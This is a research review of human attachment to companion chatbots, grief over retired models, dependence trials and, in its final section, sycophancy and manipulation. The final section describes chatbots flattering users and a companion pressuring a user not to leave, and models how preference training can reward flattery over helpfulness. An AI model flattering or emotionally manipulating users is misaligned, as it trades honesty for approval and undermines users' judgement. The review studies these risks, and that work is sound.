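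In the 2024 paper *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, Yidan Yin and colleagues found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than replies written by other people, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. This knowledge evidently doesn't prevent a bond, since Replika's users know from the first day that they are talking to software and still become attached.

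### Four markers of attachment

Attachment theory was first about the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to friends, partners and even celebrities. An attachment figure is someone a person seeks out for safety when distressed. De Freitas argues that companion chatbots meet all four of the usual criteria for an attachment figure.

| Marker | Evidence from chatbot users | Main weakness |
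|---|---|---|
| Proximity maintenance (staying close to the attachment figure) | 14 Replika users described daily sessions of minutes to hours, and some kept the app open at work | A phone app is always within reach, so staying close takes little effort |
| Separation distress | Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology | Expected grief may differ from real grief |
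| Safe haven (comfort in distress) | Conversations with a companion relieved loneliness | In another trial, daily texting with a randomly chosen person worked better |
| Secure base (confidence to explore and cope alone) | Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university | Few studies compare the effect with that of other kinds of support |

The trial that found an advantage for human texting partners isn't decisive, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

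The secure base probably matters most for psychological safety. A toddler with a secure base will cross the playground because a parent is sitting on the bench. An adult whose chatbot worked the same way might finish a conversation and phone a friend. If the chatbot provides only comfort, the user may just come back for more comfort. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for this marker is the most tentative.

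He also calls companion chatbots "hyper" attachment objects, because they combine constant availability with apparent empathy and a lack of judgement. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, but less close than to a family member. They also expected to mourn a beloved pet more than their companion. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Attachment to Replika therefore seems unusually strong for an app, but "hyper" seems an exaggeration when it is compared with attachment to family or pets. The study's sample of active users also probably leaves out most people who feel nothing for Replika.

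Attachment theorists describe a separate caregiving system, which makes people want to protect someone who appears vulnerable. A chatbot that seems hurt or lonely can trigger it. In data from Nguyen and colleagues, one user told her chatbot partner, Alaric, that she felt "really guilty" for not making more time for it. Such a user has two reasons to stay, her own comfort and Alaric's supposed needs. De Freitas predicts that this sense of responsibility draws people away from human relationships even after allowing for their own need for comfort. Researchers could test this by measuring the sense of responsibility and the need for comfort separately.

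Attachment to a chatbot is not unhealthy in itself. De Freitas thinks it can be beneficial and wants companies to remove only the features that destabilise or exploit it. He cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent their suicide. The study relied on users' own accounts, but even a small true effect would matter a great deal. Someone with nobody to talk to may have no realistic alternative to a chatbot, at least for now. The main reason for caution is that immediate comfort does not guarantee later wellbeing, as the researcher Talayeh Aledavood warns in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. A bond that does not harm a person's friendships, sleep or work gives little cause for concern.

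### How quickly a bond can form

Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI. They proposed that users first form an idea of the chatbot's mind, then begin to feel as if they are with a friend, then engage and disclose more, and finally become attached. The answers fitted this sequence, and about half of the significant links disappeared when the researchers swapped the middle two stages. But the survey measured everything at once, so it can't establish what came first. For example, people who are already attached may start to attribute more of a mind to the chatbot.

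The researchers then built a deliberately plain chatbot and invited some of the same people to talk with it once a week. Its instructions were to act as a companion, listen, and keep each reply under 150 words. It also had access to each person's earlier chats. The table shows how much higher participants rated their own companion than the plain chatbot, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
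|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Relationship intensity | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can develop the companionship they want with a new chatbot in as few as four conversations, but their data support a more modest claim. Ratings of the plain chatbot fell in week 2 and then recovered, leaving engagement and attachment at about their week 1 levels. Participants disclosed more deeply over time, but their relationship with the chatbot remained clearly less intense than the one with their own companion. Of the 110 people who completed the first week, 26 had dropped out by the fourth, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been the first to leave.

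After one conversation in week 1, participants rated a chatbot with no designed personality similarly to their own companions on many of the scales. Their feelings about their own companion strongly predicted how they rated the new one, so they probably brought a habit of relating to chatbots. The study cannot show how fast a first bond forms, because every participant already had one.

### When reliance becomes overreliance

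A nurse who tells a chatbot about a terrible shift, feels better and goes to bed is relying on it in a way that seems warranted. When people use AI to make decisions, overreliance fairly clearly means accepting a wrong answer. Comfort can't be marked right or wrong in the same way, so it is hard to say how much reliance on a chatbot for comfort is too much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore judge reliance by what it is like rather than how much of it there is. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 behaviours that may signal overreliance, along with 35 harms.

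Five annotators applied the taxonomy to 114 conversations donated by 110 adults. Signs of overreliance appeared in most of the conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Just five conversations contained 61% of the messages with these signs. The most widespread sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. Users said they had no need to talk to anyone else in only five conversations.

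The annotators found harm in 12 conversations. In one, a man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it replied by asking his name, which left him feeling ignored. Other examples are more doubtful. One user felt guilty about having cheated on a partner, and another noticed how lonely they had been only after a comforting conversation. Both experiences are painful, but it isn't clear that the chatbot harmed either user.

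Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three openly available language models could detect the 14 behaviours. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found). For 12 behaviours, at least one version of the detector met their standard, which included an F1 of 0.70 or more. The detector never found the other two, compulsive return to the chatbot and statements that the user needed nobody else. These were the rarest behaviours, with one and five examples, but they are among the clearest signs of compulsion and withdrawal.

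The best detector of people letting the chatbot judge their emotions had an F1 of 0.93 in the test, but a larger share of its flags would be wrong in ordinary use, where the behaviour is rarer. Real cases made up a fifth of the messages in each test set, compared with only 87 of 12,726 messages outside the test. If the detector's precision and recall were both 93% in the test, it wrongly flagged about 1.75% of the other messages. At those rates, it would find about 81 of the 87 real cases among the 12,726 messages and raise about 221 false alarms, so only 27% of its flags would be right. The true figure might be higher, since half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult. Nguyen and colleagues recommend mild responses to a flag, such as asking for the user's own view before offering advice, and stronger evidence before anything intrusive.

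*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a more forceful tool, which can stop a conversation or rephrase a reply before the user sees it. It looks for signs of a parasocial relationship, a term that researchers coined in the 1950s for one-sided bonds with media performers. After each message, a language model rereads the whole conversation and votes five times on whether such a bond exists. The researchers tried it on 30 conversations, ten of them parasocial:

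| Votes needed to block | Parasocial conversations blocked | Merely flattering ones blocked | Neutral ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect result in the top row is weak evidence of how well the tool would work with real users. Anthropic's Claude wrote and judged all the conversations, and it identified every parasocial one within the first three messages. A bond that grows over months is unlikely to be so obvious. The tool also processes about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot, which would make it expensive to run. If it works, it interrupts people who are already attached, which may distress them.

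### When a chatbot changes or disappears

Knox and colleagues point out that a relationship with a companion chatbot has no natural endpoint, yet can end abruptly when the company withdraws the product. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play. Users could still talk to their companions but described them as "cold" and "lobotomized". When another app, Soulmate, closed later that year, users held digital funerals. A man whom Scientific American calls Mike told the researcher Jaime Banks "I hope she can come back" after he lost his companion, Anne.

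Reddit posts became sadder after Replika's change and after OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, according to research that De Freitas describes. The reaction to Replika's change was stronger. Both times, users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to showed more signs of poor mental health and more often wanted the old version back. The sadness may well be grief rather than annoyance with a product. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of other favourite products, though they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by it.

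The largest protest was over GPT-4o, a model that critics had faulted for flattering users. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. It restored the older model for paying users after thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. In January 2026 the company announced that it would permanently withdraw GPT-4o on 13 February, giving users about two weeks' notice.

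Many of the protesters wrote about GPT-4o as they might about a dead friend. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports on an analysis of 1,482 posts from the movement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one of these posts, from a user who had named the chatbot Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye".

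Many users complained that the newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined this claim across generations of GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. The users' grief could still be real, just as someone who loses a friend is not consoled by meeting an equally kind stranger.

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) looked for patterns in how users in five Reddit communities responded to losing a chatbot. In a random sample of 500 posts, a tenth were about the end or disruption of a relationship with a chatbot. Users who grieved intensely tended to have a strong sense of the chatbot as human. Those who thought the change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who had chosen to leave showed more closure.

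Choosing to leave doesn't always bring relief. One married man had role-played as a prince with a chatbot that played a female knight who protected him. He deleted the app because it was taking up more and more of his time and thoughts, and then wrote that he felt empty and broken. Forum posts also can't show that having control over how the relationship ends reduces grief, because people who decide to leave may already be less attached. The posts probably also leave out users who got over a loss quickly.

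### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, which several families had sued over harm to teenagers, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the platform would close if no suitable bid emerged. It reminded them that they could download their data, linked to sources of support, and said that it intended to warn subscribers before changing any paid features.

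Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million and plans to keep it running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Users' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner, except those of under-18s. The bankruptcy court hearing on the sale is on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects the sale to close around the end of the month.

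Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the planned transfer of chats before the final terms of the sale came out. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The buyer had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its opening bid. A judge made the company reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the buyer.

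Continuity and privacy conflict here. Without its chat history, a character would have no record of the user's divorce or dead brother, so preserving the relationship means giving the new owner what may be the most sensitive records the user has ever produced. The terms put minors' privacy first, so teenagers stand to lose any characters and chats they have not saved. This comes a year after Character.AI stopped their open-ended conversations, a ban that several users called "absolute hell". Adults keep their companions for now, but the new owner could still change the models, as Replika did.

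### What could soften a loss

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no major platform that had designed an ending for its companions. They want companies to explain what is changing and whether it is permanent, give notice, phase a companion out gradually, let users export readable chats and offer some kind of farewell. One of their prototypes is a cloud-shaped companion whose limited lifespan the user knows about from the start. Another is meant to teach the user social skills to practise with other people. They present the prototypes as material for discussion, so it is still unknown whether any would reduce grief.

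Some of these measures could backfire. An exported chat may encourage a user to spend months trying to rebuild the companion on another system. A tearful farewell from the chatbot could make the user feel guilty for leaving it. Advance notice seems the safest proposal because it gives people time to say goodbye and tell a friend what is happening. But many GPT-4o users were in mourning before the February deadline, and their reaction doesn't show whether a longer warning would have helped or only prolonged the distress. A company that regularly retires models could test this by randomly assigning users two weeks' or two months' notice and comparing their sleep and mood afterwards.

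## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a felt need for it that persists even though using it brings little benefit or does harm. People can miss a chatbot badly without having been dependent on it, just as they can miss a colleague who has moved away. To detect dependence, researchers have to measure the need and the benefit separately and follow both over time.

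### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a slot machine that stopped being fun months ago. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for the same split in people who talk to chatbots (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). If someone wants a chatbot more while liking it less, and their health doesn't improve, they may be becoming dependent.

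The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot had notes on earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey roughly a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparing a month of sessions with a single session gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within either study.

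### How the researchers adjusted the chatbot's warmth

Relationship-seeking behaviour is behaviour that invites a social bond between a chatbot and its user. In this trial it included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. The researchers used a steering vector to make the chatbot behave this way, rather than an instruction, because a participant can undo an instruction by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool.

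The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. It processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers found another list of the same length, v, that pushes the model from formal replies towards warm ones. They added a multiple of it at layer 31:

h′ = h + λv

Each participant talked to a model with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The model is cold and formal at −1, behaves as usual at 0, and is warmest at 1.

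To find v, the researchers used nearly 16,000 training examples, each with a warm and a formal reply to the same message. Training adjusted v to raise a score for each pair:

score = 0.1 × d × (change in log-probability of the warm reply − change in log-probability of the formal reply)

The changes are differences between the model with the vector and the model without it, and d is +1 when training adds the vector and −1 when it subtracts it. Raising the score therefore makes the warm reply more likely when the vector is added and the formal reply more likely when it is subtracted. The result was hard to override. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only been given instructions.

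Besides warmth, the vector also changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Some of the effects on participants could therefore come from flattery.

### What happened over four weeks

Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after every conversation. On average, they found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. The difference in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew fonder of the others. Companies often collect ratings for preference training after a single exchange, so they would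 measure the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots when it is strongest.

The researchers measured wanting by asking people each week how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Relationship-seeking raised this separation distress by 6.04 points out of 100. It also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.83 points. A single session had no clear effect on that likelihood a month later. People felt better understood by the warm versions, but that feeling faded over the month.

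Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The rise is therefore doubtful evidence of a growing craving, since people are often a little sad when something ends. But the ending can't explain why distress rose faster with the warm versions, because everyone faced it.

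Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour at the end of the month by telling participants that the servers would shut down and letting them either leave at once or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye. About 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice those after a single session, which would put the single-session rate near 28%. But goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest version, and 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to it felt more negative towards it afterwards, so some of these goodbyes may have been said out of politeness.

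### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

Doubling the dose did not double the effect. Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers fitted a curve with three terms:

f(λ) = b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For these outcomes, b₁ was positive and the coefficients of the squared and cubed terms were mostly negative. The curve therefore rises at low doses, where the first term dominates, and falls closer to 1, where the other terms have more effect. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that jokes and remembers a bad week is pleasant, but one that gushes and claims to have had a childhood may put people off. The trial had no settings between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could lie on either side of 0.5.

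The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28. Kirk and colleagues note that this is close to the most potent dose, but it is almost as close to zero, the unmodified Llama. The scores also come from single replies, and a chatbot may become warmer over a long conversation.

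### How many people showed signs of dependence

Kirk and colleagues fitted trends in liking and wanting for each participant, then grouped participants by the direction of each trend.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% (engagement) | 13.8% (satiation) |
| Liking fell | 23.0% (dependency) | 18.1% (disengagement) |

The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so a man who liked the chatbot slightly less by the end and felt slightly sadder in the last week counts as much as one who couldn't stop thinking about it. The 23.0% is therefore not the share of people who became dependent. Comparisons between groups are more useful, because this imprecision affects every group.

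The researchers express the difference as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

Relationship-seeking chatbots led to one additional person with the dependency profile for every 23 users, compared with relationship-avoiding chatbots, an increase of about 4.3 percentage points. There was one additional case for every 11 people, or 9.1 points, when people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot were compared with people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. Together with the odds ratios that Kirk and colleagues report, these figures imply a rise from roughly 21% to 25% in the first comparison and from 18% to 27% in the second.

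Nearly a fifth of the people who debated policy with a cold chatbot also had the dependency profile. A cold chatbot may create dependence too, but it seems more likely that the profile picks up a lot of ordinary variation. "Harm" is a strong word for the profile, which describes two trends in questionnaire answers, not damage to a person's life. The 4.3-point difference is uncertain because it rests on a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025. The evidence for the 9.1-point difference is firmer.

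### Effects on mood and mental health

Among people who had emotional conversations, the warm versions improved mood in the moment by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. Warmth made no detectable difference to longer-term health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact into scores for emotional and social health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between users of the warm and cold versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects over four weeks.

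The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy. Compared with the single-session group, those who had emotional conversations had about the same emotional health, while the policy debaters were 0.09 standard deviations better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore think that emotional conversations may make people miss a benefit they could have had from another activity.

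The paper gives an estimate of 0.09 for the policy debaters with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25. This can't be right, because an interval of this kind should be centred on the estimate, and the midpoint of this one is 0.165. The interval is probably the misprint. The two topic groups were almost the same size, so their intervals should be about equally wide, but this one is 0.17 wide and the other only 0.11. An estimate of 0.09 also fits the gap of 0.06 within the trial much better than 0.165 does. The correct interval is probably around 0.03 to 0.15, which would still exclude zero.

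If the estimate is correct, it is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit. The policy debaters did seem to benefit, although people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for a single session.

### The ChatGPT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. In the paper's first version (March 2025), voice users were slightly less dependent than text users. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one. People assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who talked freely,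 but also less dependent.

These comparisons adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, which was affected by the version they were assigned. Participants averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 minutes by text. Someone who used ChatGPT for six minutes a day was therefore typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group. Comparing people with the same usage partly undoes the randomisation.

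In a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The March results on voice and topic still circulate, but the later version should replace them.

The remaining evidence is correlational. Participants who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others who had started at the same level. Those who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent.

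Most participants showed little sign of wanting to use the chatbot for longer than the minimum of five minutes a day that the researchers had requested. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. After a week, the mean dependence score was only 1.45 out of 5. The trial therefore provides little information about people who talk to a chatbot for three hours a night.

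### A year with Character.AI

Dependence could do harm even if the chatbot never gives a cruel or dangerous reply. One way is through social displacement, in which time with a chatbot or platform replaces time with other people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 adults in the United States who already used Character.AI, a companion chatbot, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later.

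People's chatbot use tended to become more social over the year. Those who used Character.AI more intensively at the start used it more for company later, even after adjusting for how much they had initially used it for company. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots at the second survey, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 at the first survey to 217 a year later.

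At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person and reported lower wellbeing. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person. In turn, an increase of one standard deviation in time in person went with 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through human contact:

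−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

On the seven-point wellbeing scale, that is at most about 0.04 of a point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, but the association was still −0.06 after accounting for contact, so contact accounts for less than a third of the total. The remaining association was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it is zero.

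Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only at the second survey, together with wellbeing, so it is unclear which changed first. Someone who had recently moved to a new city might see fewer people, feel worse and open Character.AI more often, all because of the move. Use at the start of the study had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later. When the researchers simulated chatbot use between the surveys, the link with wellbeing weakened as they gave more weight to early use. This pattern could arise because sustained use causes harm or because people turn to chatbots when they already feel low. The wellbeing scale also includes questions about loneliness, belonging and support, so part of its link with human contact comes from overlap between the measures.

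Only 37% of the original participants came back, though this is probably less serious than it sounds. About 704 of the 743 people lost had stopped using Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them, and they may have left for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Still, people who had used Character.AI most intensively and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return, while single people were more likely to. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for such differences, but no correction can fully replace the missing answers.

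These losses also make the raw averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. The average could have fallen because less satisfied people were more likely to return, even if nobody's satisfaction had changed.

### Short-term relief and findings of no effect

The best evidence that chatbots help covers the period just after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after. The average rating fell by about 7.6 points from a starting level of 36.6, and participants had underestimated how much the chatbot would help. The daily drop tended to shrink over the week. The researchers suggest that participants may have found the study's daily check-ins caring and supportive.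 They limit their claim to "the time scales of a day and a week", in a passage quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group whose daily task involved no AI, which the larger trials lacked. Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people. It could also be an unmet need, since one of the three statements used to measure it was "I want or need support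 right now".

Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had used it again, while 62% of the other group had played the word games again. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 6 were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the games. This is some of the most reassuring evidence on dependence, because it shows what people did when nobody was paying them. But even a habit-forming chatbot might be used less than Wordle, and people assigned to use Replika may have less use for it than people who seek it out.

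A finding of no difference in 155 people is also weaker than it sounds. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a trial needs

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

With about 78 people per group, Guingrich and Graziano could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. By the same calculation, detecting a difference of 0.06, which Kirk and colleagues found between topics, would require about 4,400 people per group. Adjusting for people's starting scores can reduce that number considerably, but the 155 people in Guingrich and Graziano's study would still be far too few.

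Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more positive effects on their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score higher on the social health scale. The scale may have missed small improvements, or people who feel close to a chatbot may overestimate how much it helps their other relationships. Guingrich and Graziano call the role of humanlike perceptions a possible cause for concern, which seems odd because the effects people reported were mostly favourable.

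Chatbots reduce loneliness less than human company does. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared two weeks of daily texting with a chatbot and with a randomly chosen student. Loneliness fell by about 9% with the student and 2% with the chatbot, Thomas reports in *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot*. Writing one sentence a day in a journal reduced loneliness as much as the chatbot did. Li told 404 Media that AI can ease negative feelings but "cannot replace humans to build connections". However, the human pairs had already met briefly in person.

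Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots and may also result from using them, and both can happen to the same person. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn examine the two directions in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Zhang and colleagues cite this paper among the studies that link companion chatbots with outcomes such as greater loneliness and less contact offline. To separate the two directions, researchers can measure people's chatbot use and loneliness repeatedly. If a person's unusually heavy use tends to come before unusual loneliness, the chatbot is a more plausible cause. If the loneliness tends to come first, it may be driving the use.

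### Why the results differ

These studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest, because they asked different questions about different people.

| Study | Users and amount of use | Length | Comparison | Loneliness or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One conversation a day | 1 week | Before and after each conversation | Less lonely afterwards |
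| Li and colleagues | Students, daily texting | 2 weeks | Human peer, journal | Small fall, same as journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Paid adults, at least 10 minutes a day | 3 weeks | Word games | No difference detected |
| Kirk and colleagues | Paid UK adults, 5–10 minutes each weekday | 4 weeks | Warm and cold versions | No difference detected |
| Fang and colleagues | US adults, about 5 minutes a day | 4 weeks | Text and voice, three kinds of topic | No difference by condition; heavier users worse |
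| Zhang and colleagues | Character.AI users, as much as they liked | About 1 year | Lighter and heavier users | Heavier users slightly worse |

A chatbot can relieve loneliness right after a conversation without reducing it over several weeks. That would explain why chatbots did better than writing a journal in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, which measured immediate loneliness, but no better over two weeks in Li's study. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) suggests a similar difference between feeling cared for and being less lonely. It surveyed 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more the AI gave people a sense of care and belonging, but loneliness differed only weakly between the groups.

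The result also depends on what chatbots are compared with. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and that comparison can't detect effects that both kinds share. Chatbots do better than a video but worse than a friendly student. For someone deciding how to spend a lonely evening, the most useful comparison is with what they would otherwise have done, such as phoning a sister or doing nothing. De Freitas notes that even the strongest studies of whether chatbots replace human company, a four-week trial and a 12-month panel, lacked a comparison group that didn't use AI.

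The amount of use probably also explains a good deal of the difference between the trials and the year-long study. The average participant in the ChatGPT trial used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, which leaves plenty of time for friends. Character.AI users in the year-long study chose how much to use it. At the start, their average answer fell between the brackets for 10 to 30 minutes and 31 to 60 minutes a day, and the highest bracket was more than three hours. Chatbot use could therefore displace time with friends for these users even if the trials didn't detect such an effect.

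People who seek out a companion chatbot also differ from people whom researchers pay to try one. They may be lonelier, so a chatbot could help or harm them more. Guingrich and Graziano identified 31 more vulnerable people in their Replika group, using measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions. These people did not report larger effects on their social lives, but 31 is too few to settle the question.

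These averages cannot rule out serious harm to a small share of users. Suppose a warm chatbot worsened the emotional health of one user in fifty by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged. The average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the interval that Kirk and colleagues found around zero. If a product with 10 million users had that effect, 200,000 people would be much worse off.

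## Flattery and manipulation by chatbots

When Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer, it also became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy can become manipulation, which is influence that exploits emotion, bias or ignorance instead of giving reasons.

Sycophancy and manipulation can occur separately. A chatbot that agrees that Nice is the capital of France is sycophantic but hardly manipulative, while a companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with "No, you're not going" manipulates the user without flattery. The two overlap when a chatbot offers praise instead of reasons. For example, a man who has lied to his girlfriend might ask a chatbot whether he should apologise. If it tells him he was caring to protect her feelings, he may enjoy the answer and drop the idea, although the chatbot has given him no reason not to apologise.

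Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and leaves people free to reject them. They consider attempted manipulation harmful even if it fails, because it aims to bypass the person's judgement. They call this "process harm" and use "outcome harm" for any damage from the resulting belief or action, including emotional harm such as a lasting rift with a sister. Their definition also requires manipulation to be deliberate, which is difficult to apply to a language model because it is hard to say what a model intends. Looking only at how the influence works avoids that problem.

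### How preference training can reward flattery

Suppose that the ratings used in preference training follow a simple rule:

rating = H + wP

H is how helpful an answer is, P is how pleasant it is to read, and w is the weight that raters give to pleasantness. A positive w is reasonable, since most people would rather get a kind answer than a rude one. The trouble is that pleasantness may be cheaper to produce. Say that training has to change the model by an amount c_H to gain one point of helpfulness, and by c_P to gain one point of pleasantness. Each unit of change then adds 1/c_H to the rating if it goes into helpfulness and w/c_P if it goes into pleasantness. Training gains more from pleasantness whenever

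w > c_P ÷ c_H

For example, suppose that making a model one point more helpful takes four units of change, because it has to get better at medicine or law, while making it one point more pleasant takes one unit, because it only has to add compliments. Suppose also that raters care twice as much about helpfulness, so a point of helpfulness raises the rating by 1 and a point of pleasantness raises it by 0.5. Eight units of change then raise the rating by 2 points through helpfulness or by 4 points through pleasantness, so training will make the model more pleasant despite the raters' preference for helpfulness.

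So far the user has lost nothing except a possible improvement. Sycophancy begins when the model gives up helpfulness to be more pleasant. Imagine two answers to someone who asks whether an angry email to their boss was fair:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Pleasantness | Rating if w = 0.3 | Rating if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 3 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Flattering | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |

The flattering answer scores 2 points lower on helpfulness and 5 points higher on pleasantness, so it scores higher overall when w, the weight on pleasantness, exceeds 2/5, or 0.4. Near that threshold, a modest change in the weight changes which answer training reinforces.

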